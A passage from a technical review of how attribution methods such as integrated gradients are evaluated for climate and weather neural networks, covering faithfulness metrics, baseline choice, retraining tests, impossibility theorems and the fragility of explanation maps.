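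Chen and colleagues describe this as consistency with known dynamics, not direct validation, and the three kinds of evidence differ in strength. Stable patterns don't rule out a flawed network, because it can have the same flaw in every event. The Swin Transformer's gradients also predicted its own responses to changes, although they bore little resemblance to the physics. Only the agreement with theory concerns the real ocean. That agreement depends on what scientists already expect, and they can find a plausible explanation for many different maps because they have influences from three oceans to choose from.

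## Scoring explanations when the correct one is unknown

Like CTEFNet, most networks in geoscience have neither a known answer nor a matched adjoint to compare their attribution maps with. Researchers have therefore devised measures that need only the network, its inputs and the maps. In *Unifying VXAI*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025) found 362 publications that introduce or use such measures, sorted the measures into 41 groups, and concluded that the field has no agreed standard. They also caution that someone looking at a strange map cannot tell whether the attribution method or the network is at fault.

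Bommer, Kretschmer and colleagues applied ten of these measures to climate networks in *Finding the right XAI method*. Their results show where integrated gradients scores well and badly, but several of the measures are open to objection.

### Telling the decade from a temperature map

The networks predict which decade a map of one year's average temperatures comes from, a task that Labe and Barnes designed in 2021. The maps come from 40 simulations of the years 1920 to 2080 by the climate model CESM1, and each has 13,680 grid cells. The researchers standardised every cell by subtracting its average over the training data and dividing by its standard deviation, so zero stands for an average year. A fully connected network chose the right decade for 67% of the test maps, and a convolutional network for 71%.

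Attribution methods disagreed about these predictions. For the year 2068, Deep SHAP and LRP-z gave some areas scores of opposite sign. To decide between methods, Bommer and colleagues scored them on five properties, with two measures for each:

- Robustness is how little a map changes when the researchers add slight noise to the input. One measure takes the average change, and the other takes the worst case.
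- Faithfulness here means that replacing high-scoring cells changes the prediction. Remove-and-debias (ROAD) replaces the top 1% to 50% of cells and counts how often the predicted decade stays the same. Faithfulness correlation replaces 40 random cells at a time and correlates the change in the output with the sum of their attributions.
- Randomisation is how much a map changes when the researchers perturb the network's weights, or when they explain a randomly chosen decade instead of the predicted one.
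- Complexity is how far a map concentrates its scores in a few cells. The researchers measured it with entropy and with the Gini index, which economists use for inequality of income.
- Localisation is how many of the highest-scoring cells lie in a region that the researchers expect to matter, here a box in the North Atlantic.

The worst-case measure of robustness, for a map Φ(x) and small changes δ, is

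$$\max_{\delta}\ \frac{\lVert \Phi(x) - \Phi(x+\delta)\rVert}{\lVert \delta \rVert}$$

The ten measures have different scales, so Bommer and colleagues converted them to skill scores, as meteorologists do with forecasts:

$$S = \frac{q - q_{\mathrm{random}}}{q_{\mathrm{perfect}} - q_{\mathrm{random}}}$$

Here q is the method's result and q with the subscript "random" is the result for a map of random numbers. A skill of 1 is perfect, a skill of 0 is no better than random, and a negative skill is worse than the random map. The table gives the results for the fully connected network.

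| Property | Skill of all methods | Integrated gradients and its rivals |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness | 0.85 to 0.93 | Not significantly different from input times gradient |
| Faithfulness | Below 0 to about 0.6 | In the top group, with input times gradient and LRP-z |
| Randomisation (weights) | 0.58 to 0.99 | Below the gradient and its smoothed versions |
| Randomisation (decade) | 0.1 to 0.58 | Slightly above input times gradient |
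| Complexity (Gini index) | At most 0.47 | Above the plain gradient |
| Localisation (top 10% of cells) | At most 0.33 | Slightly above most gradient methods |

Integrated gradients therefore did well on faithfulness and relatively badly on the test that changed the weights, while the gradient did the reverse. This is probably because integrated gradients multiplies by the input's distance from its baseline. Multiplying by that distance turns a sensitivity into a contribution, which the faithfulness measures test for, but the distance stays the same when the weights change.

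Bommer and colleagues acknowledge that gradient methods inevitably do worse on measures that assess explanations as estimates of each input's contribution to the output. As in the benchmark with the invented climate, the gradient's low score therefore does not mean that it misdescribes the network.

Some results depended on the architecture. In the convolutional network, a combination of LRP rules was the most robust method but less faithful than most others. A similar combination had ranked first in the circles-and-squares benchmark, which suited smooth maps.

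Bommer and colleagues recommend that scientists decide which properties matter for their task, then choose the method that scores best on them. For the fully connected network, they chose LRP-z, which scored slightly higher than input times gradient and integrated gradients, and suggested adding a gradient-based method. They concluded from the LRP-z map that the network relies heavily on a patch of the North Atlantic that cools while the rest of the world warms.

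High scores on some of these properties are weak evidence that a map is correct. A method that returned the same map for every input would be perfectly robust. Low complexity is desirable only if the network relies on few cells, and a network that averaged temperatures over the whole globe should have a spread-out map. The random map is also an easy baseline to beat on robustness, because the researchers drew new random numbers each time they altered the input.

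Localisation has two further problems. Labe and Barnes had used LRP to identify the North Atlantic as important, so a high score partly reflects agreement with earlier attribution maps. The box is also too small, with about 600 cells compared with about 1,370 in the top 10% of the map. Even if every cell in the box ranked highest, fewer than half of the top cells would lie in it, so no method could reach a skill of 0.5. The other localisation measure avoids this limit by counting only as many top cells as the box contains, but its scores were low too.

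### The replacement value decides the ranking

Faithfulness comes closest to what a scientist wants to know, but measuring it raises the baseline problem again, because a test that removes an input has to replace it with another value. Bommer and colleagues warn that the scores depend strongly on this value, and recommend random numbers between 0 and 1 for standardised weather data because they resemble noise.

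However, these replacement values are not neutral, because they are half a standard deviation warmer than a cell's average temperature, which is zero. Suppose a cell has a weight of 1 and lies 0.2 above its average. Its attribution from a baseline of zero is +0.2, so a reader would expect the output to fall when the cell is replaced. Replacing it with 0.5 instead raises the output by 0.3. Both numbers are correct, but the attribution compares the cell with zero and the replacement test compares it with 0.5.

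Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025), in *Back to the Baseline*, examined how the choice of replacement affects deletion tests, which replace the highest-scoring inputs first and record how the output changes. They tested more than 15 attribution methods on an image classifier, using over 2,000 photographs. The methods' ranking changed considerably depending on whether they replaced pixels with noise, a fixed value, a local average or a filtered version of the image.

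They also showed that the problem exists in linear models. In the earlier example of f = 2a + 3b with a = 4 and b = 1, integrated gradients with a baseline of zero assigns 8 to a and 3 to b, so it ranks a first. The gradient is 2 for a and 3 for b, so it ranks b first. If the test replaces inputs with zero, removing a changes the output by 8 and removing b changes it by 3, so integrated gradients has the better ranking. If the test instead adds noise with an average of 0.5, adding it to a changes the output by 1 on average and adding it to b changes it by 1.5, so the gradient has the better ranking.

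Picard and colleagues prove the result for zeros in any linear model. Input times gradient, integrated gradients and occlusion are then all optimal. Their proof for noise gets the direction of the ranking wrong. They look for the order that gives the lowest output, but noise that is always positive raises the output wherever the weight is positive. Ranking by the gradient is optimal if the test measures the size of the change and the weights are positive, as in the example. The main point still holds, because the effect of the noise depends on the weights and not on the values of the inputs.

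A good replacement should remove information without creating an input unlike the training data. Picard and colleagues measured the information removed by how far the classifier's outputs fell, and the image's unlikeness to the training data by its distance to the nearest training image in the network's internal representation. None of the common replacements did well on both measures, and those that removed more information generally produced images less like the training data. Most were also not neutral, since the network confidently assigned a class to an image made only of the replacement.

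Insertion tests reverse the process, starting from a fully replaced image and restoring the highest-scoring pixels first. Their rankings depended much less on the replacement, but about 80% of the insertion score came from images far from the training data, whereas 80% of the deletion score came from images still close to it. The stable rankings may therefore mainly show which methods most quickly restore an image that resembles the training data. Other researchers had proposed subtracting the deletion score from the insertion score as a remedy, but the resulting rankings still depended on the replacement.

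Realistic replacements have a different weakness, because they can restore the information that was removed. In a well-known example, a network recognises huskies by the snow behind them. If a generative model fills in the removed snow, it will probably paint more snow. The prediction then stays the same, so a map that correctly highlights the snow looks wrong. Climate data have the same problem, because an ocean cell's temperature can usually be inferred from its neighbours. ROAD fills gaps with values interpolated from neighbouring cells plus some noise, so it may leave much of the information in place.

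Picard and colleagues propose optimising a replacement image for each network so that the signals entering the network's last layer are all zero. This offered a better compromise than the existing choices. Although the image is close to the training images in the network's internal representation, it is not necessarily realistic, and it looks very different from one network to another. For a network that predicts temperature, zero signals entering the last layer would produce the temperature set by that layer's constant term. A scientist would still have to decide whether that temperature is a sensible comparison.

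### Removing inputs and training again

A network may fail on an altered input because important information is gone or because the input is unlike its training data. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, tried to separate these causes with remove-and-retrain (ROAR). They computed an attribution map for every training and test image, replaced the highest-scoring pixels with the average colour, and trained new networks on the altered images. Since the new networks are trained on images with replaced pixels, if accuracy still falls, the removed pixels must have contained information that the remaining ones lack.

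Replacing a random 90% of the pixels in images cut an ImageNet classifier's accuracy from 76.7% to 0.5%. When the classifier was retrained on images with 90% of their pixels replaced, it reached 63.5%. Most of the original drop therefore came from the images being unfamiliar rather than from lost information.

Hooker and colleagues also checked the procedure on synthetic data with 16 inputs, only four of them informative. They ranked the inputs in the worst possible order, with the informative ones last. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly as they removed useless inputs, so the worst ranking looked good. With retraining, accuracy stayed level until they reached the informative inputs.

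On three collections of photographs, the gradient, guided backpropagation and integrated gradients were no better than a random ranking of the pixels. Two methods that combine maps from noisy copies of the image did much better. One averages the squared scores, and the other uses their variance. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) later reported a similar result on small photographs. When pixels were removed according to integrated gradients, Deep SHAP or guided backpropagation, accuracy did not drop until 70% of them were gone.

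ROAR, like the retraining of FogNet, measures how well new networks do without the removed inputs, not how much the original network relied on them, so integrated gradients' poor results on it don't establish that the method explains the original network badly. *GANMEX* (2020) notes that ROAR indicates how well a method finds the key features of the dataset, rather than those a particular network uses.

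Hooker and colleagues reply that if accuracy falls, the removed inputs were very likely informative to the original network as well. This is reasonable, but unchanged accuracy does not show that the original network ignored those inputs. Suppose two ocean regions, A and B, always warm together, and a network that predicts rainfall uses only A. A faithful map gives A a high score and B zero. After the researchers remove A, a new network can learn to use B and predict just as well, so the faithful map looks useless. A less faithful map that split the score between A and B would do better, because the test would remove both regions early.

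Hooker and colleagues acknowledge the problem of redundant inputs. They remove different fractions of the pixels and expect accuracy to drop suddenly once all the redundant ones are gone. In this example, accuracy would drop only at the end, because the faithful map ranks B last. Such cases are likely in climate data because grid cells are strongly correlated.

Another objection is that the pattern of removed pixels can reveal the class. If the removed pixels are exactly those that form a bird, they leave a bird-shaped hole that a new network can learn to recognise. In *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, Rong and colleagues (2022) trained a classifier on the removal patterns alone and found that they contained almost as much information about the class as the altered images did. They concluded that this leakage affected many earlier tests with fixed replacement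 values, including ROAR, and developed ROAD to reduce it.

The leakage could unfairly lower the score of integrated gradients in particular, because its maps often keep the outline of an object. Its poor ROAR results are therefore weak evidence that it misidentifies what a network uses, though they do show that a pixel can score highly without being necessary for the task. A newer result with ROAD is more favourable to path-based methods. Kim and colleagues found that their spectral version of integrated gradients had the best overall score on three ImageNet classifiers.

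ROAR also takes a lot of computation. Hooker and colleagues tested 18 rankings at five levels of removal on three datasets, with five networks for each combination, so they trained 1,350 networks. A climate scientist could run a small version with the decade network, but not with a global weather model.

### When an explanation should change

Higgs and colleagues point out that robustness measures assume a small change in the input should cause only a small change in the explanation. This assumption can be wrong for the Earth system in a way that it isn't for photographs. Near a tipping point or a critical threshold, a small change can have a large effect, and a correct explanation should reflect this.

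Extra moisture, for example, can add a lot of snow at half a degree below freezing but adds none at half a degree above, where it falls as rain. If a network has learned this, a faithful map of its snowfall prediction should give moisture very different scores in the two cases. The map would then do poorly on the worst-case measure of robustness, and a method that blurred the threshold would do better. Low robustness is a fault only if the network itself behaves similarly at both points, which a researcher can check by comparing its responses to added moisture.

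Higgs and colleagues also object to faithfulness tests that change inputs independently. Wind, pressure and temperature constrain one another in the atmosphere, so replacing the pressure in one area without adjusting the wind produces a state that cannot occur. The network's response to that state may reveal little about how it handles actual weather.

They suggest instead changing "super-features", which are groups of variables or neighbouring cells that belong together physically. This would keep the altered inputs more realistic and would suit questions about whole weather systems. But like superpixels, these groups would lose detail, and the results could depend heavily on how the researcher chose the groups, as the fog model's results did.

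### Deletion tests on a weather model

Lucatelli, Unterhuber and colleagues (2026), in *GNN-VIEW*, adapted deletion tests to a full weather model. GNN-VIEW is a tool for inspecting graph neural networks, which pass information along connections between points on the globe. The model, which is similar to GraphCast, predicts the weather from the states six and twelve hours earlier. Its input has 166 fields, each a global map of one variable at one time, with about 4.8 million values in total.

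Their main example is Hurricane Laura, six hours after it struck the United States coast in August 2020. For a point near the storm, the model predicted the temperature at about 750 metres above sea level well but the precipitation badly. Integrated gradients attributed the predicted temperature mainly to the temperature at that height near the same point six hours earlier. No single field dominated the attribution for precipitation. Pressure-related fields and temperatures high in the atmosphere ranked highest, while moisture and wind were rare or absent among the top ten. Lucatelli and colleagues suggest, as a hypothesis to test, that the model falls back on correlations between precipitation and large-scale circulation.

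To find out whether such maps identify inputs that matter to the model, they set inputs to their training average and measured how far the prediction moved in either direction. They compared integrated gradients with two other rankings:

- a random order, averaged over three attempts
- an order based on how far the input fields were from their averages, regardless of the model

The comparison with input magnitude checks for the problem known from the randomisation tests, where the input itself could dominate an attribution map.

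Lucatelli and colleagues also never removed the target variable's previous value at the target point. The model copies this value directly to its output and then predicts a correction, so removing it would have a large effect on any forecast, and any ranking that put it first would look faithful. Keeping it in place made the test harder and more informative.

Removing individual values in the order given by integrated gradients changed the predictions for Laura more than the other orders did. Its ranking of whole fields was harder to judge, because fields with large anomalies also tended to have high attributions. The researchers therefore removed each of the 166 fields on its own and correlated the change in the prediction with the field's share of the total attribution. Integrated gradients predicted the changes better than input magnitude did. They found the same for 50 randomly chosen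 predictions and for 50 with especially large errors, which suggests the result does not depend on one storm or on accurate forecasts.

This is good evidence that the attributions reflect more than unusual weather. But the test gives integrated gradients an advantage, because the replacement value and the baseline are both the long-term average. By the argument of Picard and colleagues, methods with that baseline should do well, and input times gradient did well too. The model may also be close to linear between the average state and the actual weather, which would help because removing a value in a linear model changes the output by exactly its attribution. For the median high-error prediction, four integration steps recovered 96% of the change in the output, far fewer steps than Sundararajan and colleagues usually needed.

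The tests do not check the signs of the attributions, because they rank inputs by absolute value and measure the absolute change in the prediction. Ignoring the signs can also distort a whole field's score. If a field contributes +5 in one area and −4 in another, the tool counts 9 towards its share, but removing the field would change a linear model's prediction by only 1.

Removing a whole field also differs from removing a super-feature in the sense of Higgs and colleagues. If the researchers set the pressure field from six hours earlier to its average, the hurricane remains in the winds from that time and in the pressure field from twelve hours earlier. The model then receives a storm whose pressure pattern vanishes within six hours while its winds continue. A more realistic test of the precipitation hypothesis would be to vary the moisture and winds together, within the range of observed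 hurricanes, and see whether the predicted rain changes.

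## Mathematical limits on what attribution scores can show

Rainfall in a hurricane depends on moisture and wind together, so a method that explains a rainfall forecast has to divide a joint effect between them. Suppose a network computes f = a × b², with a = 3, b = 2 and a baseline of zero for both inputs. The output is 12, compared with 0 at the baseline. A fraction α of the way along the straight line from the baseline to the input, the values are 3α and 2α, so the gradient is 4α² for a and 12α² for b. These average 4/3 and 4 over the line. Integrated gradients multiplies the averages by the distances, 3 and 2, and assigns 4 to a and 8 to b.

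Other methods divide the 12 differently. If a and b move from their baselines to their actual values one at a time, the output stays at zero until the second one moves, and that input gets all 12. The Shapley value averages the two orders, so a and b get 6 each.

| Method | Score for a | Score for b |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 4 | 8 |
| Shapley value | 6 | 6 |
| Change a, then b | 0 | 12 |
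| Change b, then a | 12 | 0 |

All four answers are complete, so completeness does not determine how to divide an interaction between the inputs. Lerma and Lucas (2021) illustrate the choice geometrically in *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients*. For the product x₁x₂, with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 1), every path crosses a square of area 1. The score for x₁ is the area under the path, and the score for x₂ is the area above it. Changing the shape of the path can therefore give x₁ any score from 0 to 1, with the remainder going to x₂.

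In *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn defend how integrated gradients divides credit for a product. With a zero baseline, the method gives each variable a share proportional to its exponent, so in a × b², b gets twice as much as a. For x₁¹⁰⁰ × x₂, it gives x₁ a share of 100/101, while the Shapley value gives x₁ half, which they consider naive.

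But the exponents depend on how the researcher encodes the data. Suppose b is wind speed, and another group instead gives its network the square of the wind speed, c = 4. That network computes a × c and makes the same predictions, but integrated gradients now assigns 6 to each input. The Shapley value assigns 6 to each input with either encoding. Both encodings are valid, so neither of the divisions from integrated gradients is a fact about the hurricane.

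### Same score, opposite response

A scientist may care more about what would happen if an input changed than about how the output is divided among the inputs. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) asked whether attributions can answer such questions. Their examples include a loan applicant who wants to know whether a higher credit score would help, and a doctor who wants to know whether a network that reads X-rays responds to a watermark.

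Two networks can receive the same attribution score even though a small change in the input would move their outputs in opposite directions. Suppose networks P and Q each take one input, the temperature anomaly of a patch of ocean, which is 1 degree, and the baseline is zero. P's output rises steadily from 0 at the baseline to 1 at 1 degree, and continues to rise. Q's output rises from 0 to 1.1 at 0.9 degrees and then falls, reaching 1 at 1 degree. Slight further warming would raise P's output and lower Q's, but every complete method gives the patch a score of 1 in both networks because both outputs increase by 1 between the baseline and the input.

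Responses like Q's are common in nature. Many crops grow faster as the temperature rises to an optimum and more slowly beyond it. On a day just past the optimum, temperature can have a positive attribution relative to a cool baseline even though further warming would reduce growth.

The theorems extend this argument to all methods that are complete and linear, including integrated gradients and SHAP. Linearity here means that if the output is a sum of separate functions, one for each input, each input's score depends only on its own function. The theorems also require that the baseline lie outside the range of changes the user is asking about, and that the class of possible networks be rich enough to include piecewise linear functions outside that range. ReLU networks of moderate size meet this last condition.

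Under these conditions, for any behaviour near the input and any score, some network has both. Bilodeau and colleagues prove this by constructing the network. They fix its behaviour near the input, then attach a straight segment on the side of the baseline. They adjust the segment's slope until the output at the input minus the output at the baseline equals the required score. Because of completeness, the method must then give that score. Linearity extends the result to networks with many inputs.

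The main theorem describes the consequence for a user who must decide between two behaviours, such as rising and falling, from the attributions alone. Specificity is the probability that the user correctly recognises a rising network, and sensitivity is the probability that the user correctly recognises a falling one. Both are worst cases over all networks with that behaviour. The theorem states that

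$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

Tossing a coin gives 0.5 on both, and always answering "falling" gives 0 and 1. Attributions cannot improve on this trade-off, because P and Q have the same score and a rule that uses only the score must treat them alike. If the rule answers "rising" for P 80% of the time, it does the same for Q, so it is right about Q only 20% of the time.

Integrated gradients satisfies both of the theorem's requirements, so Sarpong and Commey's summary of the result, that no method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once, is too broad. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves a result closer to that description, about rankings of correlated inputs. If two equally accurate models rank a pair of inputs in opposite orders, a single ranking for both models must either be wrong about one of the models or leave the pair unranked. The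 proof checker Lean has verified the four-line proof.

### From the worst case to trained networks

A worst-case theorem does not show how often attributions mislead, so Bilodeau and colleagues also considered the functions cxⁿ − x, with c drawn from a bell curve. They calculate that, for at least a quarter of these functions, the score at x = 1 has the opposite sign to the slope. But their derivation is valid only if the baselines average zero. With n = 2 and a single baseline of 0.8, which also meets the stated conditions, the signs differ for only about 2% of the functions, because the slope changes less when the baseline is close to the input.

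Their experiments used five tabular datasets, on subjects such as credit approval and the age of abalone, and three sets of small images. For each dataset, they trained ten networks with different random seeds and computed attributions for 20 test examples. They then varied one input at a time by up to 10% of its range in each direction, to see whether the output rose or fell and whether it responded strongly. They treated these direct measurements as the correct answers.

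Integrated gradients and SHAP were close to guessing in almost every experiment. Integrated gradients generally did worse with the average of the data as its baseline than with the lowest value of each input. This matters for climate research, where a zero-anomaly baseline is also an average. The gradient and two other methods that examine only the neighbourhood of the input sometimes did much better than guessing on tabular data, but every method was close to guessing on images.

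The image results are harder to apply to climate maps. They concern small changes to single pixels, while climate scientists usually want to know about a whole region. The theorems extend to groups of inputs, but the experiments did not test groups. The experiments also did not test weather or climate networks, some of which may be close to linear.

### Uses that the theorems leave untouched

In a linear model, an input has the same effect per unit everywhere, so dividing its attribution by its distance from the baseline gives how much the output changes per unit change in the input. For any network, the gradient reliably predicts the response to a small enough change, if the gradient exists. Complete and linear methods can fail even for tiny changes because their scores depend on how the network behaves far from the input, towards the baseline.

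The theorems also do not affect the question that integrated gradients was designed to answer. In networks P and Q, the patch of ocean is the only input and accounts for the whole rise from 0 to 1, so its score of 1 is correct for both. The error is to read this score as a forecast of what more warmth would do. Bilodeau and colleagues found this kind of reading in a 2021 study of cancer trials by Liu and colleagues. That study took Shapley values near zero as a sign that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on patients' survival.

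For a well-defined question, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend evaluating the network repeatedly. To find out whether an input matters within a range, a researcher can try random values from that range and see whether the output changes. If there is a known limit on how fast the output can change, an effect of a given size must span an interval of some minimum width, so the chance of missing it falls quickly as the researcher tries more values.

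Testing many inputs jointly takes far more computation. In an example with ten inputs, about 20,000 evaluations raise no false alarms and detect over 90% of the cases where a 5% change in the inputs moves the output by more than 1%. The number of evaluations needed grows exponentially with the number of inputs.

Climate questions often need far fewer evaluations because the scientist can specify the change. To find out how a network's forecast for Central America depends on the water off Japan, a researcher could raise the input temperature there by 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5 degrees and run the network each time. The temperature of the neighbouring water should also change realistically. The results would describe only the network's response, not the climate's.

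### Class scores with an arbitrary part

Classifiers have an additional problem. The last layer of a typical classifier computes a score fᵢ for each class, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{f_i(x)}}{\sum_j e^{f_j(x)}}$$

Attribution studies often explain the score of the predicted class instead of its probability. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, point out that adding the same function g(x) to every class score leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged, because it multiplies the numerator and denominator by the same factor. The training loss doesn't change either, so the training data cannot determine g. But the gradient of every score changes by the gradient of g, which can be anything.

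Suppose a network predicts whether a season will be wet or dry from two inputs, x₁ and x₂, both equal to 1, with a baseline of zero. The score for "wet" is x₁ and the score for "dry" is 0, so the probability of a wet season is 73%. For the "wet" score, integrated gradients assigns 1 to x₁ and 0 to x₂. Adding 5x₂ to both scores doesn't change the probability for these or any other inputs, but the attributions become 1 and 5. This makes x₂ look more important than x₁, although x₂ has no effect on the forecast.

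Implementation invariance offers no protection here, because the two networks have different scores even though they agree on every probability.

*A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) demonstrates the effect on VGG19, a standard image classifier. After a change of this kind, maps based on the scores highlighted the upper left corner of the image regardless of the class, while maps based on the probabilities stayed the same. The change was deliberate, but *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (2023) notes that two ordinary training runs could also produce networks that differ in this way.

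The gradients of the scores usually look sensible, even though they can be arbitrary. Srinivas and Fleuret suggest that this is because the scores also contain an implicit model of what typical images of each class look like. They trained networks on small photographs to make this model more or less realistic. The gradient maps became better at identifying unimportant pixels when the model was more realistic, and worse when it was less so. A map of a class score might therefore show what a typical year in the 2060s looks like, when the scientist wanted to know what distinguishes it from the 2050s.

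Srinivas and Fleuret advise against using gradients of the scores. Explaining probabilities instead brings back saturation when a probability is close to 100%. This may be why *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) found that methods like integrated gradients did better with scores than with probabilities. A compromise is to explain the difference between the scores of two classes, such as "wet" minus "dry". The added function g cancels in this difference, and the difference keeps changing when the probabilities have levelled off.

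Networks that predict a quantity do not have this freedom. Adding g to the output of a network that predicts 15.4°C changes the predicted temperature, and comparison with the training data would reveal the error. A weaker form of the problem remains, because a very small, rapid ripple in the output can have a steep gradient, as discussed for the Lorenz emulator.

Such a ripple can survive averaging along a path. Suppose the network's output includes the term 0.01 sin(1000(x₁ − x₂)), both inputs equal 1 and the baseline is zero. The term never changes the prediction by more than 0.01. But x₁ and x₂ are equal everywhere on the straight line from the baseline to the input, so the term's gradient there is a constant 10 for x₁ and −10 for x₂. Integrated gradients therefore adds 10 to the score for x₁ and subtracts 10 from the score for x₂. Ordinary training is unlikely to produce such an extreme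 ripple.

### Maps that change while the prediction stays the same

Attribution maps can also change drastically when the input is altered instead of the network. Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, searched for tiny changes to photographs that would alter the map but not the predicted class. They tested the gradient, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT, a relative of LRP that compares each unit's signal with its signal for a reference input. They altered the photographs in 300 small steps to lower the scores of the most important pixels, move the centre of the map, or concentrate the scores in a chosen area. All three methods were vulnerable. In the published examples, the altered photographs look the same as the originals, but the maps highlight different parts of them.

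The search by Ghorbani and colleagues only had to preserve the predicted class, so the network's confidence could change. Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, set a stricter condition. They looked for an altered image x̃ that minimises

$$\lVert h(\tilde{x}) - h^{t} \rVert^2 + \gamma\, \lVert g(\tilde{x}) - g(x) \rVert^2$$

Here h is the attribution map, hᵗ is the target map, g lists the network's outputs for all classes, and γ sets the balance between the two goals. With this procedure, they gave a photograph of a dog the attribution map of a cat. They repeated it with 100 photographs for each of six methods, including integrated gradients and LRP. The maps closely resembled their targets, and the predicted class never changed. The outputs typically changed by about 0.001.

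A small change in the inputs can move all the credit from one input to another without changing the output. Suppose a function outputs the larger of x₁ and x₂. At (1.00, 0.99) the output is 1, the gradient is 1 for x₁ and 0 for x₂, and integrated gradients with a zero baseline gives x₁ all the credit. At (0.99, 1.00) the output is also 1, but x₂ gets all the credit. Both attributions are faithful, because the output depends on a different input in each case.

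Dombrowski and colleagues attribute the effect to curvature. The inputs that give the same output form a surface, and the gradient is always perpendicular to it. Where the surface bends sharply, a short step along it changes the gradient's direction a lot. In the example, the inputs with an output of 1 form a right-angled corner at (1, 1), and the two points lie on either side of it. ReLU networks have many such corners.

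The remedy is to round them off by replacing each ReLU with a smooth function called softplus:

$$\mathrm{softplus}_\beta(z) = \frac{1}{\beta}\ln\left(1 + e^{\beta z}\right)$$

The function is almost identical to ReLU when β is large and bends gently when β is small. Dombrowski and colleagues prove that, as long as the gradient does not become too small, its direction can change by at most a constant times β for each unit of distance along the surface. They replace ReLU with this smoother function only when computing the map, so the predictions do not change. With β around 1, maps of the altered photographs again resembled the original maps. An attacker who knows about the smoothing can target the smoothed map, but this is considerably harder.

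Averaging the maps of many noisy copies of the input works about as well, but takes 10 to 50 times as much computation. Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022) prove in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* that integrated gradients scores can change abruptly in networks with ReLU units, but not in networks whose gradients vary smoothly.

Smoothing with β = 1 gives both points in the example a gradient of about 0.5 for each input. This stops the map from jumping but also hides the fact that the output depends on only one of the inputs. Smoothing therefore suits a scientist who wants to know what the network relies on in a general area, but it can mislead one who is studying a real threshold.

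Nobody is likely to deliberately alter a sea surface temperature map to change its attributions, and ordinary measurement errors are not chosen to do the most damage. But two observational datasets can differ slightly everywhere, so a scientist can compute the attribution map with each and compare the results.

### What the axioms single out

Defenders of integrated gradients can reply that its way of dividing the output follows from stated axioms. The impossibility theorems do not refute this, because none of the axioms requires a score to predict how the output changes when an input changes. However, the proofs that only integrated gradients satisfies the axioms have needed several corrections since 2017.

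For completeness, Sundararajan and colleagues assumed only that the output is continuous and has a gradient almost everywhere. Lerma and Lucas point out that this is not enough. Cantor's staircase, for example, climbs continuously from 0 to 1 although its slope is zero almost everywhere, so its gradients add up to 0 instead of 1. Lerma and Lucas prove completeness for functions with a limit on their steepness, which ordinary ReLU networks satisfy, provided the gradient exists at almost every point of the path. The gradient condition can fail if the path runs exactly along a kink. This happens with the function that returns the larger of two inputs when the inputs are equal and the baseline is zero.

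The claim that only path methods, or averages of them, satisfy the axioms had a more serious gap. Lundstrom and colleagues note that the cost-sharing theorem behind it assumes that costs never fall when demand rises and that nobody's share is negative. Neither assumption holds for neural networks, and without them the claim is false.

A path that overshoots and turns back can give an input a negative score even though raising that input never lowers the output. For the function x₁x₂, a path from (0, 0) to (2, 0), up to (2, 1) and back to (1, 1) gives scores of −1 for x₁ and 2 for x₂, which add up to the correct total of 1. Lundstrom and colleagues repair the theorem by adding an axiom that no score may be negative if the output never falls as inputs move from the baseline towards their actual values. The methods that satisfy all the axioms are averages over paths that never turn back, and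 they include integrated gradients and the Shapley value.

Curved paths can also satisfy the symmetry axiom, contrary to the original claim that only the straight line does. The axiom applies only to interchangeable inputs that have equal baselines and equal actual values. Lerma and Lucas constructed paths that are straight in those cases and curved in all others, though they saw no practical reason to use these paths.

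Lundstrom and Razaviyayn close this gap by requiring that a change of units, such as from Fahrenheit to Celsius, leave the scores unchanged when the baseline is converted too. With this requirement, integrated gradients is the only method that uses a single path, along which no input reverses direction, and treats interchangeable inputs equally. The theorem does not apply to the Shapley value because it averages over many paths.

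Other axioms exclude the Shapley value directly. One of them, proportionality, requires each score to be proportional to its input when the output depends only on the sum of the inputs and the baseline is zero. Suppose rain begins when the moisture from two sources exceeds 2 units, and the sources supply 1 and 2 units. The output is ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 2), which equals 1. Integrated gradients assigns one third to the smaller source and two thirds to the larger, while the Shapley value gives each source half. The proportional answer is attractive here because a unit of moisture has the same effect whichever source it comes from. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn acknowledge that the axiom is less obviously sensible for inputs of different kinds.

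*Interpretability*, a post from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, defends integrated gradients with an axiom about coordinates. Researchers can describe the signals inside a network in many equivalent coordinate systems. Under the axiom, if they choose one in which the whole signal lies along a single axis, that axis should get the entire attribution. Climate scientists make a similar change when they describe a temperature map by the strengths of a few large patterns instead of by its grid cells. A straight line stays straight in the new coordinates, but changing one grid cell at a time follows a different path from changing one pattern at a time. The argument still relies on the original claim about path methods, so it needs the correction by Lundstrom and colleagues.

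Apollo Research also concedes that it has no principled way to choose the baseline, and all these theorems assume that one has already been chosen. In the comments on its post, one critic rejects completeness itself and sees no reason to care about the gradient at the baseline. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn doubt that a single best method exists, because economists have proved that no cost-sharing method has every desirable property. They expect that axioms suited to other purposes would rule out integrated gradients and favour a different method.

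## Combining several methods in a study of Arctic sea ice motion

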